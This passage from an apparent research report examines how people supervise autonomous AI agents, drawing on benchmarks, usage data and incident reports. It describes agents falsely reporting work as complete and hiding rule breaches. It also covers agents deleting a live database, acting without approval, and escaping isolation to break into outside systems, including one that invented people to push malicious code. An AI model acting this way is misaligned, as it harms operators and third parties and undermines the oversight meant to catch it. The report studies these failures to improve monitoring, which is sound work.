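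Agents also drifted from their instructions. Bansal and colleagues told Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, to protect every customer from the first day. In its worst run, it misread one normal order for onions and concluded that protection cost more than it was worth. It then switched protection off 31 times in two days, and the business ended the quarter with a $13,913 loss.

Looping is harder to identify, because an agent may have a good reason to look at something twice. In BizAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made an average of 191 tool calls per run, compared with 112 in the reference solutions. About 16 of these repeated an earlier database query exactly and got the same answer. A limit on calls would stop some of this waste, but also some runs that would have succeeded. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a limit of twice the reference number would have cut the model's success rate from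 43% to 27%.

These failure rates don't apply directly to ordinary businesses. Bansal and colleagues kept 18 of 42 candidate tasks. They dropped any delayed problem that would have done too little harm to a buyer who ignored it, so their agents faced more costly surprises than a typical buyer would.

### Correct results that hide a breach

An operator who checks only the final result can miss harm done along the way. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The agent empties the account to pay a $60 bill, but later refunds bring the balance back above $20, so the closing balance doesn't show that the rule was broken.

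Zhao and colleagues checked the full history of each run as well as its outcome. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached the requested result but broke a rule along the way in five of 150 runs, four of which involved the reserve. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 14 runs, or 22% of its runs with the right outcome. Some of these breaches were only attempts to act before getting approval, which the system rejected. Claude Opus 5 broke no rules in its 32 successful runs. Hidden breaches therefore seem less common in the best models, though 32 successes are too few to show that the rate is low.

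### False reports of completion

Operators who return to a finished run usually start with the agent's final report. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents extended their own programs in steps, each with a time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it reported a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. Agents usually stopped once their code passed the tests they could see or had written themselves.

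Agents gave the same clean report for 73% of the steps that succeeded. If half of all steps fail, a clean report raises the chance that a step succeeded from 50% to only 58%. The two Claude models named gaps in their failed steps more often (68% and 52%) than any other model (at most 37%).

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research Team asked 12 models to review a set of files and compared their final reports with the files they had opened. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, or about 55% of all runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. An operator can easily catch this false claim with a program that compares the list of files with the agent's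 record.

Other false claims take more work to catch. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built or improved other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases. But the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The researchers found nine final reports that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial work. The numbers are small, but they suggest operators should spend their checking time on claims of success.

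A report can also be wrong when the task has succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives examples of reports that misdescribe what the agent observed or what a file contains. Comparing claims of success with test results won't reveal such errors. They matter most for standing agents, because whoever works on the system next may rely on the description.

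Reading the agent's reasoning may not help either. Most companies with closed models show customers only a model-written summary of it. Bansal and colleagues examined 91 decisions to hold back an order, all of which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had explained in its notebook. The reasoning summaries explained none of them. DeepSeek's reasoning, which is available in full, explained 43 of 45 similar decisions.

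A notebook is more useful, if the agent keeps one. The simulator rejected notes that were too long and told the agent to split them. Gemini 4 Argon often failed to split them, and in 15 of its 54 runs it went at least 40 days without saving anything. An operator returning after such a run would find no notes for nearly half of the quarter.

### Finding the decisions that an agent didn't mention

If the final report is unreliable, somebody has to read the record of the run. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an automatic monitor can do this. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, covers consequential decisions that an agent makes without raising them with the user. A decision is consequential if it affects the task's goals, its constraints or the meaning of its results, even if it isn't a mistake. For example, an agent may be right to drop incomplete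 records from an analysis, but this changes which people the analysis describes, and the user may want to decide.

The benchmark has three sets of 100 cases, all from software engineering:

| Set | What the monitor receives | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | A program and its description, from which the researchers have deleted four or five requirements | Rules that the program follows but the description leaves out |
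| SilentSwap | A complete description and a program with five altered behaviours | The alterations and the code responsible |
| FeedbackTrace | A real session between a user and a coding agent, cut off just before the user objected to something | The decision that led to the objection |

The SilentSwap alterations resemble the silent defects that Dissanayake's participants had to find. One alteration makes a program score answers by similar meaning when the description requires an exact match. Each alteration had to leave the program's existing tests passing, so an operator who ran only those tests would see nothing wrong. A new test for the altered behaviour had to pass before the change and fail after it. AI models drafted much of the material in all three sets, and people reviewed it. Two reviewers working independently agreed on 92% to 94% of the reference answers.

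Eight models served as monitors: three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), two DeepSeek models, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. They read either the original material or a version organised by a method Sun and colleagues call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a session, an ordinary program groups each request with its actions and replies, and links related groups. The monitor then reads the groups and judges what the user should know.

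On the original session records, the monitors scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the decision, and they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. The graph raised these ranges slightly, to 0.28–0.52 and 37–61%. The graph helped more with finding altered code, where every monitor improved.

Sun and colleagues analysed the misses of three monitors that used the graph. By subtraction, these monitors found the following numbers of items, according to one of the two AI models that judged the answers:

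| Monitor | Deleted requirements identified (of 484) | Altered behaviours located (of 500) | Decisions in real sessions identified (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 226 | 361 | 43 |
| GLM-5.3 | 211 | 389 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 122 | 279 | 41 |

The other judge was stricter about the real sessions and gave each monitor credit for only 34 or 35. In most of the misses, the monitor had the relevant evidence but failed to recognise why it mattered. The monitor had the evidence in 69% to 81% of the misses in the two sets based on programs, and in all the misses in the real sessions, so better search would fix only a minority of them.

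The monitors were also told something operators wouldn't know: that each altered program contained exactly five changes and that every session contained a decision worth raising. Sun and colleagues removed this advantage in a separate test, with 50 sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that didn't. On the original records, Kimi K3 raised an alert for 50% of the sessions that needed one and 40% of those that didn't, which is little better than guessing. GLM-5.3 with the graph distinguished the two groups best, raising alerts for 54% and 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph raised alerts for 94% and 84%.

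Suppose an operator comes back to 100 finished runs, ten of which contain a decision that needs attention. At these rates, GLM-5.3 would flag about 20 runs, including five of the ten, so an operator who read only those would miss about half of the important decisions. Luna would flag about 85 runs, including nine of the ten, so the operator would still have to read most of the runs. Either monitor could still help the operator choose which runs to read first.

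The scores may understate what current monitors can do, because Sun and colleagues ran every model with extended reasoning switched off or set to low. But the selection of sessions probably makes the scores overstate it. Each real session was included because a user noticed something and objected, so the set omits decisions that no user noticed, including the hidden failures an operator most needs a monitor to catch.

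Sun and colleagues also tried a review before the agent delivers its final report. They gave Codex a checklist and the graph, and ran it on five tasks that recreate known problems. In one, a check of a connection to an outside service passed because the program reused a stored reply instead of contacting the service. Codex reported that the check had passed when there was no review, but with the review it told the user that the live connection was still untested. Codex raised the main problem in time in all five tasks with the review and in none without it. These results demonstrate the review but don't measure how well it works in general, because each task had one run in each condition and the review asked about the kinds of problem that the tasks contained.

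### Short summaries and the work of checking

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that leaving an agent alone moves the work of checking but doesn't remove it. Somebody must decide beforehand what the agent may do, the software must keep enough evidence during the run, and somebody must then examine the result and repair any damage. People affected by a mistake also need a way to challenge it.

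They see two dangers in this arrangement. The first is that when an agent has taken hundreds of steps, a short summary can leave out the one that mattered. The second is that the agent may write the explanation, check the work and state how confident the user should be, which leaves the user with no independent evidence. A detailed log doesn't solve either problem if the user reads it after the payment has gone out.

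The tests above support the point about compression. A summary of the payment task could correctly give the closing balance but omit the hour when the account was empty. A short summary can avoid this. The reference answers for the real sessions in AgentMonBench are three sentences long and state what the agent decided, what effect that had and what the user should confirm. The shop's owner needed only one sentence, saying that the agent had begun to merge customers who shared a surname and a postcode. Choosing that sentence is the hard part, and the monitors chose correctly less than half the time.

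The claim that delegation shifts the work of checking is convincing, but Shi and DiFranzo don't measure how much checking remains. Delegation can still save time overall, but it saves less than it appears to if the operator accepts the agent's summary and someone else has to repair the damage later. That person may never have chosen to use the agent, like the shop's customer whose order history went to her daughter.

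Shi and DiFranzo recommend that the agent stop for approval just before an action that is consequential or hard to reverse, rather than at every step. For example, an agent filling in a form would ask before submitting it. The request should show the exact change and whom it affects, because "shall I proceed?" gives the user too little information.

To see whether developers describe such arrangements, they examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Forty clearly described the agent's tools and 37 clearly described records of its actions. Only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, only four clearly described an independent check, and only two clearly described a way to undo or repair the effects. One person did most of the coding, no second coder tested its reliability, and the documents are not a representative sample. Companies may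 also have controls that they don't publish. The audit is therefore evidence about what outsiders can learn, but provides little evidence about how well the systems work.

### The effect of waiting

Hardly any of these tests show how the chance of finding a failure changes when review is delayed. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), many long tests end as soon as the agent reaches its goal, and the researchers grade only the final product. The monitors in AgentMonBench received the complete records they needed all at once, whereas the shop's owner arrived after the server had overwritten the most important line of the log.

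The closest substitute is the length of the record, which usually grows with the length of a run. Sun and colleagues divided the real sessions into three groups by length. With the original records, three monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. With the graph, they did so in 53% of the longest. Longer sessions may also contain harder decisions, so length may not explain the whole difference.

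Researchers could measure the loss from delay more directly with the produce simulator, because they can restart a run from any morning and change what happens next. Bansal and colleagues did this to test what would have happened if two models had placed the orders that their own notes called for, and found that the businesses would have gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales. The same method could show how much smaller the gain is if a person places those orders one, two or four weeks later.

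## Observations and surveys of how people supervise agents at work

Simulator tests do not include the operator. Researchers have analysed company logs, interviewed developers and followed a group of reviewers for three months to learn how often people look at a working agent and what makes them look. Most of this evidence comes from real work, unlike the evidence from experiments. Its main weakness is that logs of what people did seldom show what they missed.

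### How long agents work between requests

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, which can see how customers use its products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from beginning to end, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an e-mail. The sample covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably join the actions into complete runs.

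Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models.

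These figures probably understate how much agents run unattended, because they cover only interactive sessions, in which a user types requests and reads the replies. An agent that starts by itself every night doesn't appear in them. A turn's length also doesn't show whether anyone was watching. One user may sit through a 45-minute turn, while another sets a 45-second task and goes to lunch. The second user's absence usually does little harm, because the agent stops after 45 seconds and waits, but it may already have sent an e-mail by then.

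A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It also leaves out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. A typical session had about four turns, and each request set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The shop's failure began when the agent made a decision about how to do its task and loosened its matching rule.

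Claude rated each user's expertise in the task. A request from an expert set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts, who are best able to check an agent's work, therefore have the most work to check. Their knowledge seemed to help when something went wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' sessions ended in a success that Anthropic could verify, compared with 4% of the novices'.

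### Approving less and interrupting more

When Anthropic collected the data for its first study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

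Anthropic concludes that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action, and says the important thing is that people can intervene.

It also suggests that people could give agents more freedom than they do. Models can complete tasks that would take people hours, but nearly all turns are short. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

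But an interruption rate doesn't show how often users should have stepped in. If users interrupt 9% of turns, always for a good reason, they catch nine in ten failures when 10% of turns go wrong, but only three in ten when 30% do. The fall in interventions at Anthropic could likewise mean fewer problems or less attention, although the higher success rate favours the first explanation.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with a failure. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the rise in interruptions with experience may be a side effect of the settings, because users who have switched approvals off can't stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges,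 and people who had bad experiences with the agent may have given up before their 750th session. The figures are good evidence that experienced users still do some supervising, but weak evidence that they do it well.

In the sample of tool calls, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of the calls on complex ones. Claude classified the calls, as it had the reasons for interrupting, and Anthropic's privacy rules kept it from reading most of the underlying data. In the cases Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the percentages as upper limits. People may still have reviewed some of this work later, outside the data Claude could see.

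Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible. If such actions were spread at random, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one, but they must cluster in certain jobs. An agent that answers customers may take an irreversible action every few minutes, while one that edits a test copy of a program never takes any, so the average is of little use to either operator.

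### How many dangerous requests people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all such requests. It promotes a feature in which a software check replaces most requests for approval, so Anthropic had a reason to publish numbers that make human approval look bad.

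Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

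The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people at work might do better. Still, 13.6% is far below the 39% of silent defects that Dissanayake's participants fixed, even though the danger was easier to see here. Dissanayake's participants were responsible for delivering correct code, whereas these testers had to get past each request to continue their task. This resembles the complacency experiments, in which other work drew people's attention away from visible failures.

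Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. Plans may deserve rejection more often than commands do. But a plan also arrives once, when the user has to decide something, and is probably easier to read carefully than the fiftieth command.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with the software check. Deleting rows from a live database counts as serious. Since the safety system had flagged these sessions as suspicious, the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the difference may partly reflect different kinds of work.

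### What developers say they do

Researchers can't tell from logs why somebody looked at an agent or what they did with its output afterwards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft, and nearly all 17 used agents several times a week.

The interviewers found four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits and standing instructions before handing over a task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then worked out a plan with the agent, often splitting the task into small pieces. Some watched it work, and nearly all reviewed the result. These categories partly reflect the interview structure, since the interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run. Still, much of the effort came before the agent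 started the task. Several developers said they planned carefully because repairing the code later would take longer.

The developers rarely monitored the agent live. Most never set out to read its reasoning as it worked, and those who did look only skimmed it. The interviewers suggest that the tasks were too small to be worth watching. People usually looked because of a rough cue, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One developer had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent would start doing things nobody had asked for.

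This fits the 17% of interruptions in Anthropic's data that came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Monitoring running time is an easy and sensible way to catch an agent stuck in a loop. It would not have helped the shop's owner, whose agent began to work five times faster when it went wrong.

Developers who saw a problem in time couldn't always correct it. One said that an agent rarely got back on track after new instructions, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. For triage, this means the time needed to repair a failed run may include a full second run.

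Reviewing the result was the form of oversight that developers discussed most, and they used four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the list of changes or the agent's explanation for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

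One developer released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month before, because every line looked legitimate to them. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if the answers agreed. This is better than skimming, but two agents will also agree if they misread an unclear request in the same way.

The interviewers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read, rather than as laziness. This view has some support, since the developers were most relaxed about prototypes and more careful with code that had to fit into a larger system, where one of them read and approved every line. But the shortcuts all fail on errors that are hard to see. The silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment passed the tests, and most of the altered programs in AgentMonBench would look fine to somebody skimming them.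 The last shortcut is the worst, because it reduces checking where the operator is least likely to notice an error by chance.

The check-interval model also leaves out the work of re-reviewing. An agent asked to fix one thing may change others, so the developer has to read everything again. A developer who needs three rounds of corrections may do four full reviews, and will probably be least patient during the last.

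Seventeen interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. These interviews also took place before agents could do much of what they do now. If people skipped live monitoring because runs were short, they may have gone back to it as runs got longer, or they may have kept their habit of not watching on runs where it does more damage.

### Reviewing an assistant for three months

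Operators of standing agents have to keep reviewing the agents' work for months, but hardly anyone has studied people doing this. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course over one lecture period. The course gave its 159 students an AI assistant that discussed exercises with them. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

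The assistant only chatted, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. But the tutors' job closely resembles reviewing the records of an agent that answers support mail, because they worked after the fact, had other duties, and could read only part of the material. The minimum of 40 reviews a week comes to 480 over 12 weeks, and the students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If each interaction was one conversation, the minimum covered less than a fifth of them.

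Faas and colleagues attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires. The workload was manageable, and tutors liked being free to decide how to do the reviews. But it bothered them that the work was repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether it made any difference. The researchers changed the assistant in response to the tutors' comments only once, when they revised its instructions in week nine. The tutors brought up the reviews less and less in the weekly meetings.

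They also didn't know what standard to apply. One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this, because someone responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave. The same is true of an agent. Until the operator writes down what counts as a failure, two reviewers can read the same record and disagree about whether anything is wrong, and nobody can count the failures they missed.

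In week nine the researchers also added six features or changes to the system. Tutors most liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. The filter made the work less dull. If operators copy it, though, reviewers who pick the conversations that interest them will see few routine ones, and a failure that looks routine may go unread for months. An operator could let reviewers choose some records and assign the rest at random.

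After the changes, all but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery, though they still doubted that their comments mattered. The study covered only eight people and about three weeks of use, so this is only a hint. It also didn't count the errors that tutors caught or missed, so it can't show whether boredom made them worse at finding problems. It does show why the tutors wanted to stop looking, which was mainly that they saw no result from their work. An operator can remedy this by telling reviewers what happened to each problem they reported.

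### When the work outgrows the reviewers

The tutors had a fixed quota, but in most companies the amount to review grows with the number of agents. The best evidence of what happens as it grows comes from programming. Developers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before the change is added.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months. By then it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, according to its own labels.

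The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
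| An automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Given these shares and the growth in volume, roughly nine times as many pull requests a month received no human review. The number that received a written comment still rose by about two thirds, mostly because more people were reviewing. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. People may have a limited monthly capacity for careful review, which agents don't increase.

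The fan-out formula assumes that an operator with too many agents leaves some of them waiting. At this company, most of the extra work went through without waiting, with a lighter check or no human check, so the operator's limit would not have shown up as a queue.

Quality didn't obviously drop as more changes went unreviewed. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

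People also revert or fix a change only after somebody notices a problem. A defect that takes two months to detect would not appear in a two-week window, and a hidden failure might never appear. Fewer careful reviews could even make the figures look better for a while, because people would find fewer mistakes. The company's experience is therefore consistent with AI review that works, but also with defects that nobody has found yet. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, and its developers chose how much to use it.

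Public repositories show a similar decline for some contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories of 224 organisations and measured the share of pull requests that had at least one formal review by a person other than the author. This share stayed at about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people caused it.

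Human review was least common for contributors whom the analysis classes as fleet operators. The share of their pull requests reviewed by a human fell from about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, to below 30%. Their pull requests were already reviewed much less than other contributors' in early 2024, so running many agents explains only part of the difference. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites other repository studies with a similar result, in which people often guided the agents but didn't independently inspect the code.

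Reviewers say that their job has changed and their load has grown. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 71% said that their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said that they moved to these broader questions because there was too much code to read closely. The change could still be an improvement if software handles the small mistakes and leaves people free to ask whether the code change makes sense. But such a review could easily miss the shop's failure, because the design was fine and one matching rule was wrong.

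Developers who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who didn't use it. This is weaker evidence against AI review than it seems, because developers who are falling behind have the most reason to try it. Only 9% of invited developers took part, and those with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

The measures respondents found most helpful included more organisational support for reviewing and more checking by the author before a colleague sees the work. Newman and colleagues recommend, for example, that authors go through an AI review and correct their code before submitting it. In this report's terms, the author is usually the operator, who knows what the agent was supposed to do and can still send the work back. A colleague who receives the finished change has to work out both the task and the agent's decisions,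 often while several other changes are waiting.

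## Case reports of failures found late

Unlike a company log, a case report starts from a failure that somebody eventually found, so it can often show when the failure began, what sign it gave, who noticed and when it stopped. These five cases are ordered from the fastest harm to the slowest.

| Case | Harm began | First known sign | Who noticed | Harm ended | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
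| The database of PocketOS, a software company | 24 April 2026 | Live systems went down | The company | After nine seconds | Over 30 hours of disruption |
| Internal data at Meta | March 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | After almost two hours | No known misuse |
| One agent's cloud bill | 9 May 2026 | An odd request to a hobbyists' network | The hobbyists | After 24 hours | $6,531.30 |
| Test runs at the UK AI Security Institute | 25 July 2026 | Unusual data leaving a test system | The institute's security team | 28 July | No known harm |
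| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | 11 July 2026 | Forbidden internet access in late May | OpenAI staff | 13 July at Hugging Face, 19 July at OpenAI | A break-in to 41 servers and the copying of private code |

### Nine seconds

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* gives his account. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found login details that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem itself and sent a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The command deleted the live database and its backups, which were on the same storage volume.

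IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports more than 30 hours of disruption, or 12,000 times as long as the deletion took. No check interval helps against harm this fast. Somebody watching the screen would have had only a few seconds to read the command, realise that it affected live data and interrupt the agent. A request for approval would have allowed more time, but few of the testers in Anthropic's study refused a clearly dangerous command, and this one may have looked harmless. By its own explanation, the agent had guessed that the command would affect only the test environment.

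Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that sent the same command could not undo it. Railway later recovered the data and gave programs the same 48 hours, so an operator who checks once a day can now restore a deleted database, although customers have to do without it until then.

Most of the account comes from Crane, who had reasons to blame his suppliers. IBTimes UK notes that others raised the possibility of user error. Crane also published the agent's "confession" to guessing and breaking its rules. A security executive quoted by ITPro finds this revealing, but it was generated afterwards in reply to a question, and such accounts are often unreliable. Railway's description of its delete command is stronger evidence, because Railway had nothing to gain from admitting that the command took effect at once.

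### Two hours and a day

The Meta case began with a question on an internal forum. An engineer asked an agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours afterwards employees could reach company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

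Futurism reports that the advice was inaccurate, and that Meta's spokesperson emphasised that the agent hadn't made any technical changes itself. That is a fair description, but when an operator uses the common safeguard of denying an agent permission to change settings, a colleague with that permission may still do what the agent recommends. Live monitoring might not have helped either, because the agent's record would have shown an ordinary forum reply, and only somebody who knew the right answer could have seen that the advice was wrong.

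The two hours include noticing the problem, understanding it and closing the access, so detection alone took less than two hours. With one check a day, the data would have stayed open for an average of 12 hours before anyone noticed. Meta says it has no evidence that anyone exploited the access. This is more reassuring if its systems recorded who opened which data.

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that asked on 9 May to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure, in order to index it. The agent had a key to its operator's Amazon cloud account. It told the hobbyists that the operator had set a deadline for the following week, when the key would expire. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a cloud bill for $6,531.30.

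If the agent spent at an even rate, the loss was about $272 an hour, a rare real value for L in the check-interval formula. With the earlier assumptions of a $10 check and one failure in 50 hours, the best interval would be just under two hours. A check after eight hours would have kept the bill to about $2,200. A spending limit of $100 would have stopped the agent after 22 minutes without anyone checking. The agent did have a different kind of limit. It said that its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories.

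Hobbyists on the network noticed the agent almost immediately. At 08:48 on 9 May one wanted to close its request, and by 10:24 another was worried that it would scan everybody's machines. But they could not switch off a stranger's Amazon account, so their concern did not end the operator's delay in noticing. They also had little reason to protect the operator. Some tried to catch the agent in tarpits, traps meant to keep a language model busy, which may have added to the bill. Lan Tian's account is from the network's side, so it is better evidence of what the agent did there than of when its operator noticed the cost.

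### Three days of test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Most were part of one sustained effort by Anthropic's Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people who urged the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

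This activity started on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI attributes the late detection to its monitoring, which watched network traffic in general because nobody had built a monitor to follow the runs themselves.

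Outsiders, including the maintainer and a member of the public, had been suspicious while the agent was still working. The member of the public opened the code only in an isolated environment. But they were dealing with invented people, so they had no way to warn the operator. The same thing happened at DN42, where people knew the operator only by a username. Giving an agent a working contact address for its operator might shorten some delays, if the agent used it honestly and somebody read the messages.

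The alert led AISI to one run. AISI then found the other cases by using software and expert readers to search the records of all 122 runs. If the first agent had not caused unusual traffic, AISI might not have learned of any of them. It is now reviewing older evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other. Nine is a high count for the 43 runs Mythos 5 made, but the test was unusual. In some runs, an error in the instructions implied that the task had no permitted solution, which AISI thinks may push a model towards forbidden ones. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

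### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills got past their isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the dates of the warnings and of what its staff did about them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents using the internet without permission |
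| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity knocks out an internal service, staff discover that the agents had taken control of it. They take it offline and fix some of the weaknesses |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
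| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert comes in, and staff begin to stop the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its own agents to the break-in |

OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in. More than eight days passed between its agents' first success at Hugging Face and the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI took another day to connect the two. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the incident. For part of that time, OpenAI was asking about the break-in without knowing that its own agents were responsible.

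A team saw the agents' forbidden internet access in May, around the time it began and more than six weeks before the break-in. It is unclear whether that team had the authority to stop the agents, so the detection delay may not have ended then. It had certainly ended by 27 June, when the on-call team considered stopping the run and advised against it. From then on, the problem was that people did not act on what they knew.

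The decision of 27 June may have looked reasonable. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation are supposed to attack things, so tracing suspicious activity to such an evaluation can seem to explain it. The on-call team also had to decide whether a possible danger justified a definite interruption. If one alert in 100 is serious, pausing is worthwhile only when the harm it would prevent in the serious case is more than 100 times the harm done by the pause. That is probably true for an agent that might be attacking other companies, but a team that has seen many harmless alerts may never do this calculation.

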